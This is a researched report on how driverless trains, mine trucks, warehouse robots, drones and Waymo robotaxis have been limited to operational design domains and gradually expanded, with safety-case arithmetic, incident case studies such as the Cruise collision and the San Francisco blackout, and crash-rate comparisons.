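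Engineers call the overall argument that a system is safe a safety case. Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a US Senate committee quotes a definition of it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes specific legal requirements, such as a minimum following distance, from general ones. A pass/fail test can show that a system meets a specific requirement, but for a general one the manufacturer also has to supply a convincing argument.

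Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, sits on the board that makes the final decision, along with the chief product officer and a co-chief executive. He reports that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed that the company's safety-case programme follows industry standards. Such an audit covers how the company builds its argument, but outsiders still can't judge whether the results are good enough. The numerical targets are left out by Favarò and colleagues, who say that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure.

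### Detecting the edge

All this evidence applies only inside the domain, so the system needs a monitor that estimates the current operational domain and compares it with the ODD, attribute by attribute. Position comes from satellites and a map, the time from a clock, and rainfall from a sensor or camera. Some limits are easy to respect, such as the edge of the map, because a route planner can keep the car inside it. Fog and rain are harder because they build up gradually and the readings fluctuate. If the limit is 2.5 mm of rain an hour, a reading that wavers between 2.4 and 2.6 would switch the system off and on repeatedly. Engineers might therefore set the alarm at 2.2 and let the system resume only below 1.8. They also need a rule for conditions the car can't measure, and the cautious choice is to treat an unknown condition as outside the ODD.

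Some developers also use a detector for unusual input, which measures how far a camera image, for example, differs from the data the model learned from. It does a different job from a domain monitor:

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Light traffic on an approved road | The same road a mile beyond the approved map |
| **Unusual input** | A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume | A flooded construction zone |

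A detector for unusual images would miss that a car has driven off its map, because the road looks the same. A domain monitor would catch this but miss a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, because pedestrians are inside the domain whatever they wear. The car that has left its map has to hand over control or stop, while the one that meets the costumed pedestrian can usually just slow down and leave them room.

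Even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose a car leaves its domain in one minute out of 10,000. The monitor detects 99% of exits and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. On average, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **1 minute with an exit** | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| **9,999 minutes without one** | 99.99 | 9,899.01 |

Of about 101 alarms, 0.99 are real, or roughly 1 in 100. Even perfect detection would barely change this, since it would add only 0.01 real alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about half of all alarms would then be real.

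One way to reduce false alarms is to respond only when the monitor raises an alarm in two consecutive minutes. If the monitor's errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 1% to 0.01% and still catch 98% of exits from the domain that last through both minutes. But low sun that interferes with a camera will probably still interfere with it a minute later, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the car's response by a minute, which is a long time on a motorway.

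The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. One false alarm every 100 minutes does little harm if the car only slows down, but a lot if it stops in traffic. If each alarm sends a question to a person, the company needs enough people to answer. A fleet of 800 cars with this monitor would send about eight questions a minute on an ordinary day.

### Stopping and asking for help

If a car reaches the edge of its domain and nobody is ready to take over, ISO 34503 requires it to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end in a minimal risk condition, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026). In Waymo's 2020 paper, the car continues, pulls off the road or stops in place, depending on the fault and the traffic. After a total failure, backup computers apply the brakes, but with a milder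 fault the car can still drive to a side street and park.

A minimal risk condition may not be safe, because the lowest available risk can still be too high. Brettin and colleagues make this point, as does *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what happens after a vehicle has stopped in such a condition. Several of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They concluded that braking this way could be unsafe because of the vehicle behind.

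Developers use remote assistance to keep such stops short. A person elsewhere receives information from the car and gives it advice, for example that it may go around a parked lorry, while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. Both depend on a connection. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks outside its domain and gets help from a remote operator. If the connection fails partway through, the operator can't control the car, and the automated system may not be able to stop it properly because it wasn't designed to drive there. They propose allowing remote operation only where a separate system on board can still bring the car to an adequate stop.

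Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that some pauses shouldn't count as a minimal risk condition. If a car waits for advice in a live lane in a way a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably a Level 3 system, because it needs a person to get it out of trouble. For years he has pressed for SAE's standard to set a minimum for what qualifies as a minimal risk condition.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

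On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise later explained in a recall notice that the software had classified the collision as a side impact and so had tried to move the car out of traffic. That is often sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case the car needed to stay still, but nobody was in it to get out and check what had happened.

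The street was inside Cruise's approved domain, so a monitor that checked the road, the weather and the time would have found nothing wrong. The car needed information about its own situation, specifically that a person was underneath it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

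### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Two years later, many of Waymo's cars in the same city stopped when they should have kept moving. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, as Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its operation was much smaller.

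Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited, which made the congestion worse. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

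Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops not caused by dark traffic lights, such as those in ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.

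A backlog can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than assistants can handle them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 assistants each need a minute per request. Hardly any car waits at 15 requests a minute, but at 30 the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Waiting cars also obstruct others, which can lead to more requests. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures from that evening. He points out that someone might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

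The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the emergency management, fire and police departments. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

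In an earlier, smaller incident in June, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response. The problem can also occur without a power cut. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on minimal risk conditions, cites a March 2026 case in which a Waymo car blocked medics responding to a mass shooting in Austin.

Waymo's filed domain was broad enough that cars facing a dark traffic light were still inside it. The domain describes conditions around one car, but the trouble arose because so many cars needed help at once. Tests of single cars would probably not have revealed this problem. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but hundreds of cars in the same blackout, relying on the same remote assistants, are closer to one trial than to hundreds.

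Waymo's readiness criteria covered improper stops and accounted for fleet size. But an average can hide stops concentrated in a short period. For example, a fleet could meet a yearly target for minutes stopped per thousand miles even if most of those minutes fell on one evening.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This relieves the bottleneck by removing a precaution, so the cars now have to handle dark lights safely without it. The 7,000 crossings in December are some evidence that they can. But even if all 7,000 had been faultless and unaided, the rule of three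 would only put the failure rate below about 1 in 2,300 crossings.

SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to scale their emergency plans with fleet size and test those plans in exercises with city agencies. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. That would be a harder test than the blackout, because an earthquake could knock out the mobile network along with the traffic lights, leaving the cars unreachable by remote assistants or the new blackout warning.

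## In what order have other machines been let into more open places?

Operators of older driverless machines have usually had far more control over the machines' surroundings than Waymo had in San Francisco, where it could not keep the traffic lights working during the power cut or clear the streets around its cars. They put the machines on sealed tracks, in gated mines or behind warehouse fences, and often rebuilt the site to suit them. Some of these machines have run for decades, but few have moved to more open places.

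### Railways

Driverless metros came first. In 1981, the Japanese city of Kobe opened the Port Liner, which runs on an elevated track to an artificial island. Lille, in northern France, opened its driverless metro in 1983. No road crosses either track, and both systems have platform barriers with doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. Because the barriers keep passengers off the track, the train doesn't have to recognise a person in front of it. The track also steers the train, so the computer only has to control speed, stops and doors.

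At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one fully automated metro line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). These lines totaled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro network. Riyadh has since opened the longest driverless network, at 176 km, according to Gulf News' *List* (2025). The worldwide total could double by 2030, according to research by the operator RATP Dev, described in Railway PRO's *Study*.

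All of this growth has been in closed places, because UITP counts a railway as a metro only if it has its own right-of-way. Cities have built new closed lines or converted old ones, as Madrid is doing with Line 6. Conversion takes more than new software. Community of Metros' *Research* compares operators' experience of such projects and also covers platform doors, other passenger safety equipment, staffing and emergency plans.

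Ordinary railways are much harder to seal. Mainline trains pass over level crossings and through long stretches of country that people and animals can reach, and trams share streets with cars and pedestrians. Nearly all mainline passenger trains and trams still have drivers. The best-known exception is a freight railway in Western Australia, where the mining company Rio Tinto began running driverless iron ore trains in 2018. Rio Tinto's *World first autonomous trains deployed* describes it as the first automated heavy-haul, long-distance rail network. The trains cross open country where hardly anyone lives.

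Even so, unexpected things can happen on a private railway. In May 2024, one of the driverless trains hit the back of a broken-down train while workers were repairing the front of it, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. The workers got clear before the collision.

### Haul trucks

Rio Tinto first tried driverless haul trucks in 2008, with the manufacturer Komatsu, according to AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*. Ten years later the company was expanding to a fifth site and a fleet of 100 trucks. By the time a BBC reporter visited, Rio Tinto had more than 360 driverless trucks in the Pilbara, about 84% of its trucks there.

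The company's driverless trucks follow set courses inside a gated zone, and the remaining human-driven trucks work in a different part of the site. Any other vehicle that enters needs a high-accuracy GPS unit. Before the reporter's car went in, a controller confirmed by radio that it was visible on the system. The system then placed a virtual bubble around the car, and the trucks slowed or stopped to stay clear of it. A screen in the car showed the route each truck was about to take.

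A truck in this mine therefore doesn't have to identify a car by sight or guess where it is going. It uses lasers and radar to detect things without a GPS unit, such as a rock that fell off the truck ahead. The ground causes more trouble. The reporter saw rough roads stop a couple of trucks, and wet roads have made others lose traction. Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, analysed incidents reported to regulators. He found cases where staff in the field lost track of what was happening around them, which better screens might have prevented. He also warns that people can come to trust the trucks so much that they put themselves in danger.

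Surface mines had 5,684 autonomous haul trucks in July 2026, including 3,843 in China, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). The total includes trucks that are equipped for driverless operation but don't yet use it. China had only 562 two years earlier, Mining Technology reported. Autonomous and autonomous-ready machines still make up only about 4.2% of the trucks, loaders and surface drills in operating mines, according to Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*. Most mines haven't automated at all, even though they are private sites.

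Driverless trucks reached public roads much later. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, some 17 years after Rio Tinto's trial. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. A highway truck shares the road with vehicles that have no GPS unit linked to its system. It also can't simply stop in its lane whenever a situation is unclear, as a mine truck usually can.

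Aurora also began outside mining, with founders from the self-driving car programmes of Google, Tesla and Uber. Pronto, another American company, moved in the opposite direction, from highway trucks to mines and quarries. It has since agreed to equip more than 100 trucks for the building-materials company Heidelberg Materials, according to Mining Technology.

### Warehouse robots

In 2012, Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots carry shelves of goods across a fenced floor. The robots navigate by markers on the floor, and workers at the edge pick items from the shelves that arrive. Amazon later introduced a vest that lets the robots detect the worker wearing it, roughly as the GPS unit does in the mine, so that someone can go in to clear a fault without shutting down the whole area.

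In 2022, a decade after buying Kiva, Amazon announced Proteus, a robot meant to move freely among workers. By mid-2025 the company had deployed a million robots, including both fenced and unfenced ones.

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. In Axios' *Why robots need fences*, from May 2025, Melonee Wise of Agility Robotics said that trials had to take place inside cages until the machines could safely interact with workers. Engineers can test in a cage whether a robot can lift boxes all day without dropping them or falling over, but they learn little about how it behaves around people, because the cage keeps people out.

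### Automated lane keeping

Regulators can limit automated driving to public roads that are already partly closed off. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. It came into force in January 2021 and originally applied to highway driving at up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The regulation's text, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), restricts these systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

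In June 2022, the UN's forum for vehicle rules raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. It also added provisions on minimal risk manoeuvres, emergency vehicles and data collection, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The restriction on roads stayed the same, so this second stage let cars do more without admitting them to more open roads.

This was still a large step, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the distances are:

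60 km/h: 16.7² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres

130 km/h: 36.1² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 109 metres

The faster car has to detect a stationary obstacle from almost five times as far away, even before allowing for reaction time, so a domain can become much harder without becoming more open.

Permitting a system also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the S-Class when the system was approved for speeds of only up to 95 km/h in Germany.

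### One drone over two places

Drone regulators have a more detailed way to grade environments. *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, sets out the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for deciding how much evidence of safety a drone flight needs. Its target is less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency added this version to its guidance in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

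An operator first works out the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density beneath the flight. Each tenfold increase in density generally adds one class. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified calculation:

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × people in the impact area

Suppose a drone crash kills everyone in an area of 20 square metres, an invented figure. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.1 people on average, so the drone can lose control no more than once in 100,000 hours to meet the target of one death per million hours. Over farmland with 5 people per square kilometre, the average is 0.0001, so the drone could lose control once in 100 hours, a thousand times as often, and still meet the target.

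A drone that is 2 metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second and flies beyond its pilot's sight might first be used to inspect a fenced industrial site. The operator keeps uninvolved people out of the site and a buffer around it, which as a rule of thumb should be at least as wide as the drone's flying height. This counts as a controlled ground area, so the ground risk class is 1. For the same drone over a town of up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the class is 6.

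The next step is to assign an air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. The British version of the method, UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, puts ordinary uncontrolled airspace in class c. But a drone that stays below 50 feet inside private property, or within 100 feet of a building, may be in what the regulator calls an atypical air environment, which is class a because crewed aircraft hardly ever fly there.

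JARUS combines the two classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI:

| | Atypical airspace (class a) | Ordinary uncontrolled airspace (class c) |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlled site (ground class 1)** | SAIL I | SAIL IV |
| **Town (ground class 6)** | SAIL V | SAIL V |

Clearing people off the ground does little to lower the SAIL if a light aircraft may be overhead. On the controlled site, the SAIL falls to I only when the airspace is nearly empty too. If the pilot instead keeps the drone in sight, the air risk falls from c to b and the SAIL from IV to II. Under this method, operators can therefore lower the SAIL both by restricting where the drone flies and by keeping a person involved.

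The SAIL determines how thoroughly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design. Here is how many objectives fall under each requirement:

| | Nothing to show | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAIL I** | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **SAIL IV** | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| **SAIL V** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 14 |

At the low level, the operator generally only declares that it meets the objective. At the medium level, it must provide supporting evidence, such as test results, and at the high level, a competent third party must verify that it meets the objective. For the low flight over the fenced site, the operator makes eight declarations. For the town, it needs outside verification on 14 objectives and evidence on the other three.

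The operator can reduce the requirements by reducing the risk. A parachute of medium robustness would lower the town's ground class from 6 to 5 and the SAIL from V to IV. Lowering the ground class to 4 would not reduce the SAIL further in ordinary airspace, because the air risk alone keeps it at IV. To reduce it further, the operator would also have to make encounters with aircraft less likely, for example by flying near a busy airport at 3 am, when few crewed aircraft are about (JARUS, 2019).

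Finally, the drone might leave its approved area. JARUS has operators consider the surroundings as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 km in this case. Suppose the fenced site is in the middle of the town, and the operator can't assume buildings would protect people from the drone. The SAIL I flight then needs medium-strength containment, while a SAIL V flight needs only low-strength containment. The SAIL I flight needs more because its operator has shown much less about the drone's reliability, so safety depends more on keeping the drone inside the area.

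SORA and Regulation 157 both base permission on where a machine operates, but for different reasons. Regulation 157 limits automated lane-keeping to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned, which removes road users the system might fail to handle. The population density used in SORA mainly affects how many people a falling drone could hit, and the drone may be no more likely to fall over a town than over a field.

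### Why many machines stayed where they started

In most of these sectors, machines worked without people in closed places years before similar ones did so in open places. But the closed systems mostly spread to other closed places. Metro automation went from city to city, and mining trucks went from mine to mine and then to quarries. This record is good evidence that closing a place off makes automation possible sooner, but much weaker evidence that working in a closed place prepares a machine for an open one.

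One obstacle is that the alterations usually depended on a single owner. Rio Tinto can require a GPS unit in every vehicle that enters its mine, and it keeps the gains from automation. In shared airspace, JARUS leaves common rules and structures, such as reserved drone corridors, to the authorities, because an individual operator can't impose them on everyone else. The UK CAA notes that how much drone flights beyond the pilot's sight can expand depends on restrictions on other aircraft, such as compulsory equipment or loss of access. Those restrictions fall on other pilots, who may gain nothing from the drones. A city that wanted every cyclist to carry a transmitter would face the same problem on a larger scale.

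Companies also had financial and labour reasons to automate some closed places. Workers at the Pilbara mine fly in and stay for several days at a time, and driverless trucks can keep going through breaks and shift changes. Rio Tinto's head of operations there estimates that automation raised productivity by about 15%. One controller oversees about 25 trucks. The company says it moved drivers to other work, so nobody has lost a job. Companies would have had strong reasons to automate such mines early even if the driving had been no easier than on a highway. We therefore can't tell from the historical order how much of the head start came from the closed environment and how much from the profit.

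Openness also doesn't explain the order between sectors very well. Driverless metros carried crowds of passengers 27 years before Rio Tinto tried a driverless truck in a region where nobody lives permanently. Tracks probably made much of the difference, since a train cannot swerve and doesn't have to choose a path between obstacles. Law matters too, because a mine owner can decide who enters its site, while a drone operator needs permission from an aviation authority. In Finland, applications for flights in SORA's category currently take about 12 months, according to Traficom's *SORA 2.5*.

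*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* describes how automation is moving from controlled industrial settings into open farm fields. Developers can't simply reuse a domain written for roads, because soil, crops and growth stages vary, and a combine harvester has to thresh grain as well as drive. The paper therefore proposes a separate way to describe farm domains.

Drone regulators have written similar caution into their rules. Their lowest-risk category, confusingly named "open", covers many drones with a safety record. JARUS doesn't let operators automatically count that record towards approval for riskier flights, because the operations differ and the environment is likely to be more dangerous.

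## Did starting in limited areas work for self-driving cars?

Waymo's taxis are among the few driverless machines that began in a restricted area and moved into steadily more open ones. The company opened its service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. By November 2026, it ran driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Its cars crash far less often than human drivers on city streets. But news also broke in November 2026 that California had barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

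### From the Phoenix suburbs to Southern California

Waymo's first service area was a group of Arizona suburbs with wide streets and dry weather. Arizona had no approval process like California's, and a company only had to certify that its cars could obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo's cars had driven very little without a driver by then, so its evidence of safety came mainly from supervised driving and simulation.

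San Francisco followed in 2022, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. California requires two approvals. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews the company's ODD and issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether the company may charge for rides. It reviews a passenger safety plan, which explains, for example, how riders can reach a person for help and what happens if someone outside the car threatens them.

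Each time Waymo expands its area, it needs the DMV's approval again, and it has sent the CPUC a revised plan each time as well. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates:

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| **San Francisco and part of San Mateo County** | By December 2022 | August 2023 |
| **Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula** | January 2024 | March 2024 |
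| **More of the Peninsula, including San José** | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| **Much more of Northern and Southern California** | November 2025 | August 2026 |

A few weeks before the DMV approved Los Angeles, Waymo (2023) published a comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering seven million driverless miles. Its cars had 85% fewer injury crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo had only begun driverless trips in Los Angeles that year, so these figures mostly described other cities. The company was relying on its results in Phoenix and San Francisco to be a good guide to Los Angeles.

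Waymo has since turned this inference into a standard procedure. Its *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes how the company compares the cars' driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. Employees usually take the first driverless rides, followed by the public.

The latest expansion in California took much longer than the previous two because the CPUC asked for more information on how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during a major disruption. San Diego's transit agency also protested, citing the San Francisco power cut and warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. It wanted local governments to have a say. CPUC staff ruled these objections out of scope because the DMV is responsible for road safety and the commission had already settled its policy on local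 control.

Under new state regulations, local officials can respond to an emergency by declaring a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, Sierra Daily News reports. This lets a city shrink the domain for a few hours, but the city still can't refuse an expansion.

### Why freeways came late

A freeway looks like an easier place to start than a city street because it has hardly any pedestrians or cyclists, and most of the time a car only has to stay in its lane and keep its distance. Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, notes that many self-driving projects tried freeways first. Google's project, which later became Waymo, could drive on them under an employee's supervision by 2013.

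Waymo's customers had to wait until November 2025 for freeway rides, which made the service much less useful until then. In a 2023 race across the Phoenix area, a Tesla took the interstate and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo car, which had to avoid freeways, took nearly 55 minutes.

The hard part was removing the supervisor. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, calls freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup, as quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. One reason is that dangerous situations are rarer on freeways, so a company learns more slowly how its cars handle them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a dangerous situation every 1,000 miles in a city and every 20,000 miles on a freeway. By the rule of three, showing that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them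 takes 3,000 such situations without a failure:

City: 3,000 × 1,000 = 3 million miles

Freeway: 3,000 × 20,000 = 60 million miles

Mistakes are also worse at higher speeds. A car at 65 miles per hour has about 3.4 times as much kinetic energy as it does at 35, and it needs to detect obstacles from much further away. When the software can't handle a situation on a city street, the car can usually stop where it is, but stopping in a freeway lane may be the most dangerous option.

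Waymo expanded to freeways in the usual stages. *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced driverless freeway trips for Waymo employees in Phoenix. In March 2024, the CPUC allowed Waymo to carry passengers on Bay Area freeways, but at first it used them only with a human driver. It opened freeway trips to the public 20 months later, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area.

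Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, and other testing, but gives no crash rate for those miles. At the invented rate above, five million miles would include only 250 dangerous situations. If the car handled all of them correctly, that would show it mishandles fewer than about 1 in 80.

Keeping cars off freeways also caused problems. One night in April 2024, a Waymo car heading back to its San Francisco depot reached a closed road beside a freeway ramp. Its only other route was the freeway, which it wasn't allowed to use without a driver, so it pulled over among the traffic cones. Other cars followed it, and six Waymo vehicles got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

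### Snow in Denver and approval in Munich

In 2026, Waymo opened driverless rides in Denver, its first commercial city with significant snowfall. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets under five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. It can operate in a snowy city without adding snow to its ODD if it suspends service when it snows.

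Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* describes the evidence for expanding into winter weather. The company has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It has also tested cars on ice at closed courses and simulated rare storms. This is useful preparation, but tens of thousands of miles is a short distance for estimating crash rates.

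Waymo has more freedom to decide this in Denver than it will have in Munich, where it hopes to open a service in late 2027. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, mostly steps in after something goes wrong. In the European Union, an authority must approve the type of vehicle first. Under Regulation 2022/1426, this approval covers the ODD, including its weather limits, and the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the ODD's boundary.

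TNW also reports that small-series approvals are limited to 1,500 fully automated vehicles a year across the EU, so staging by fleet size is partly written into the rules. Waymo's first steps in Munich are the same as in America, with mapping and then tests with specialists at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

### The crash record

The best independent evidence is the IIHS study, which used crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes to the police, so a raw comparison would make driverless cars look worse than they are. The researchers removed duplicates and crashes that happened with the automation switched off. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They included crashes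 that set off an airbag, but not ones where somebody complained of pain and then left.

Only 22% of the crashes qualified, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo car. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time. People drove 222 billion miles in the same places and had 4.06 crashes per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

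Reduction: 1 − (1.28 ÷ 4.06) ≈ 68%

With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%. The researchers may also have misjudged some reports, but human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. For such errors to account for the whole difference, the researchers would have had to miss two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes.

Waymo's own, more recent comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. That 95% reduction means about three crashes instead of 58. The estimate is uncertain because the count is so small, but even the upper end of its 95% range, about nine crashes, would be an 85% reduction.

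The two sources agree that Waymo's cars crash less overall, but they disagree about where its advantage is greatest:

| | IIHS: crashes a person would report, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| **San Francisco** | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| **Los Angeles** | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| **Austin** | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer |

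San Francisco has the smallest reduction of the three larger samples in one column and the largest in the other. This may be partly because Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crowded districts have more crashes, so the adjustment can raise the human benchmark that Waymo's cars are compared with. That benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. But the two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, so the adjustment may not explain most of the difference.

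Both compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and reckless ones. According to Domonoske, in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, many safety experts would prefer a comparison with professional drivers, or at least with people who are driving properly. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average driver (an invented figure), IIHS's 68% reduction would shrink to about 37%.

Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average driver shows how they change current safety, and that nobody has reliable mileage data for sober drivers alone. That is a fair answer if the question is whether replacing average driving with robotaxis makes roads safer. But a robotaxi ride may well replace a ride with a sober taxi driver, and then the average is too low a standard.

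The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its data include no cities that get much snow. IIHS's data end almost a year before the public freeway service began. The cars' good record on city streets is a reason to expect competent driving elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how often they enter closed freeway lanes.

### Failures during the expansion

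Some problems grew because the fleet did. A Los Angeles Times analysis found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The failures that led to recalls are more informative because they had causes other than fleet growth.

American drivers must wait while a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop but sometimes set off again too early. The cars had a feature for staying out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what others would do, and as a result some cars were wrongly classified as blocking the bus and moved off.

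Waymo rolled the release out widely in September, noticed the first case that month and updated the whole fleet in November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of happened after the update (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Expanding one area at a time offers little protection against this kind of fault, since an update can reach every city at once.

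The problem with floodwater was easier to contain. On 20 April 2026 in San Antonio, one of the cities Waymo had recently added, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had no permanent fix yet, but narrowing the domain could reduce the risk. In May it went further and paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

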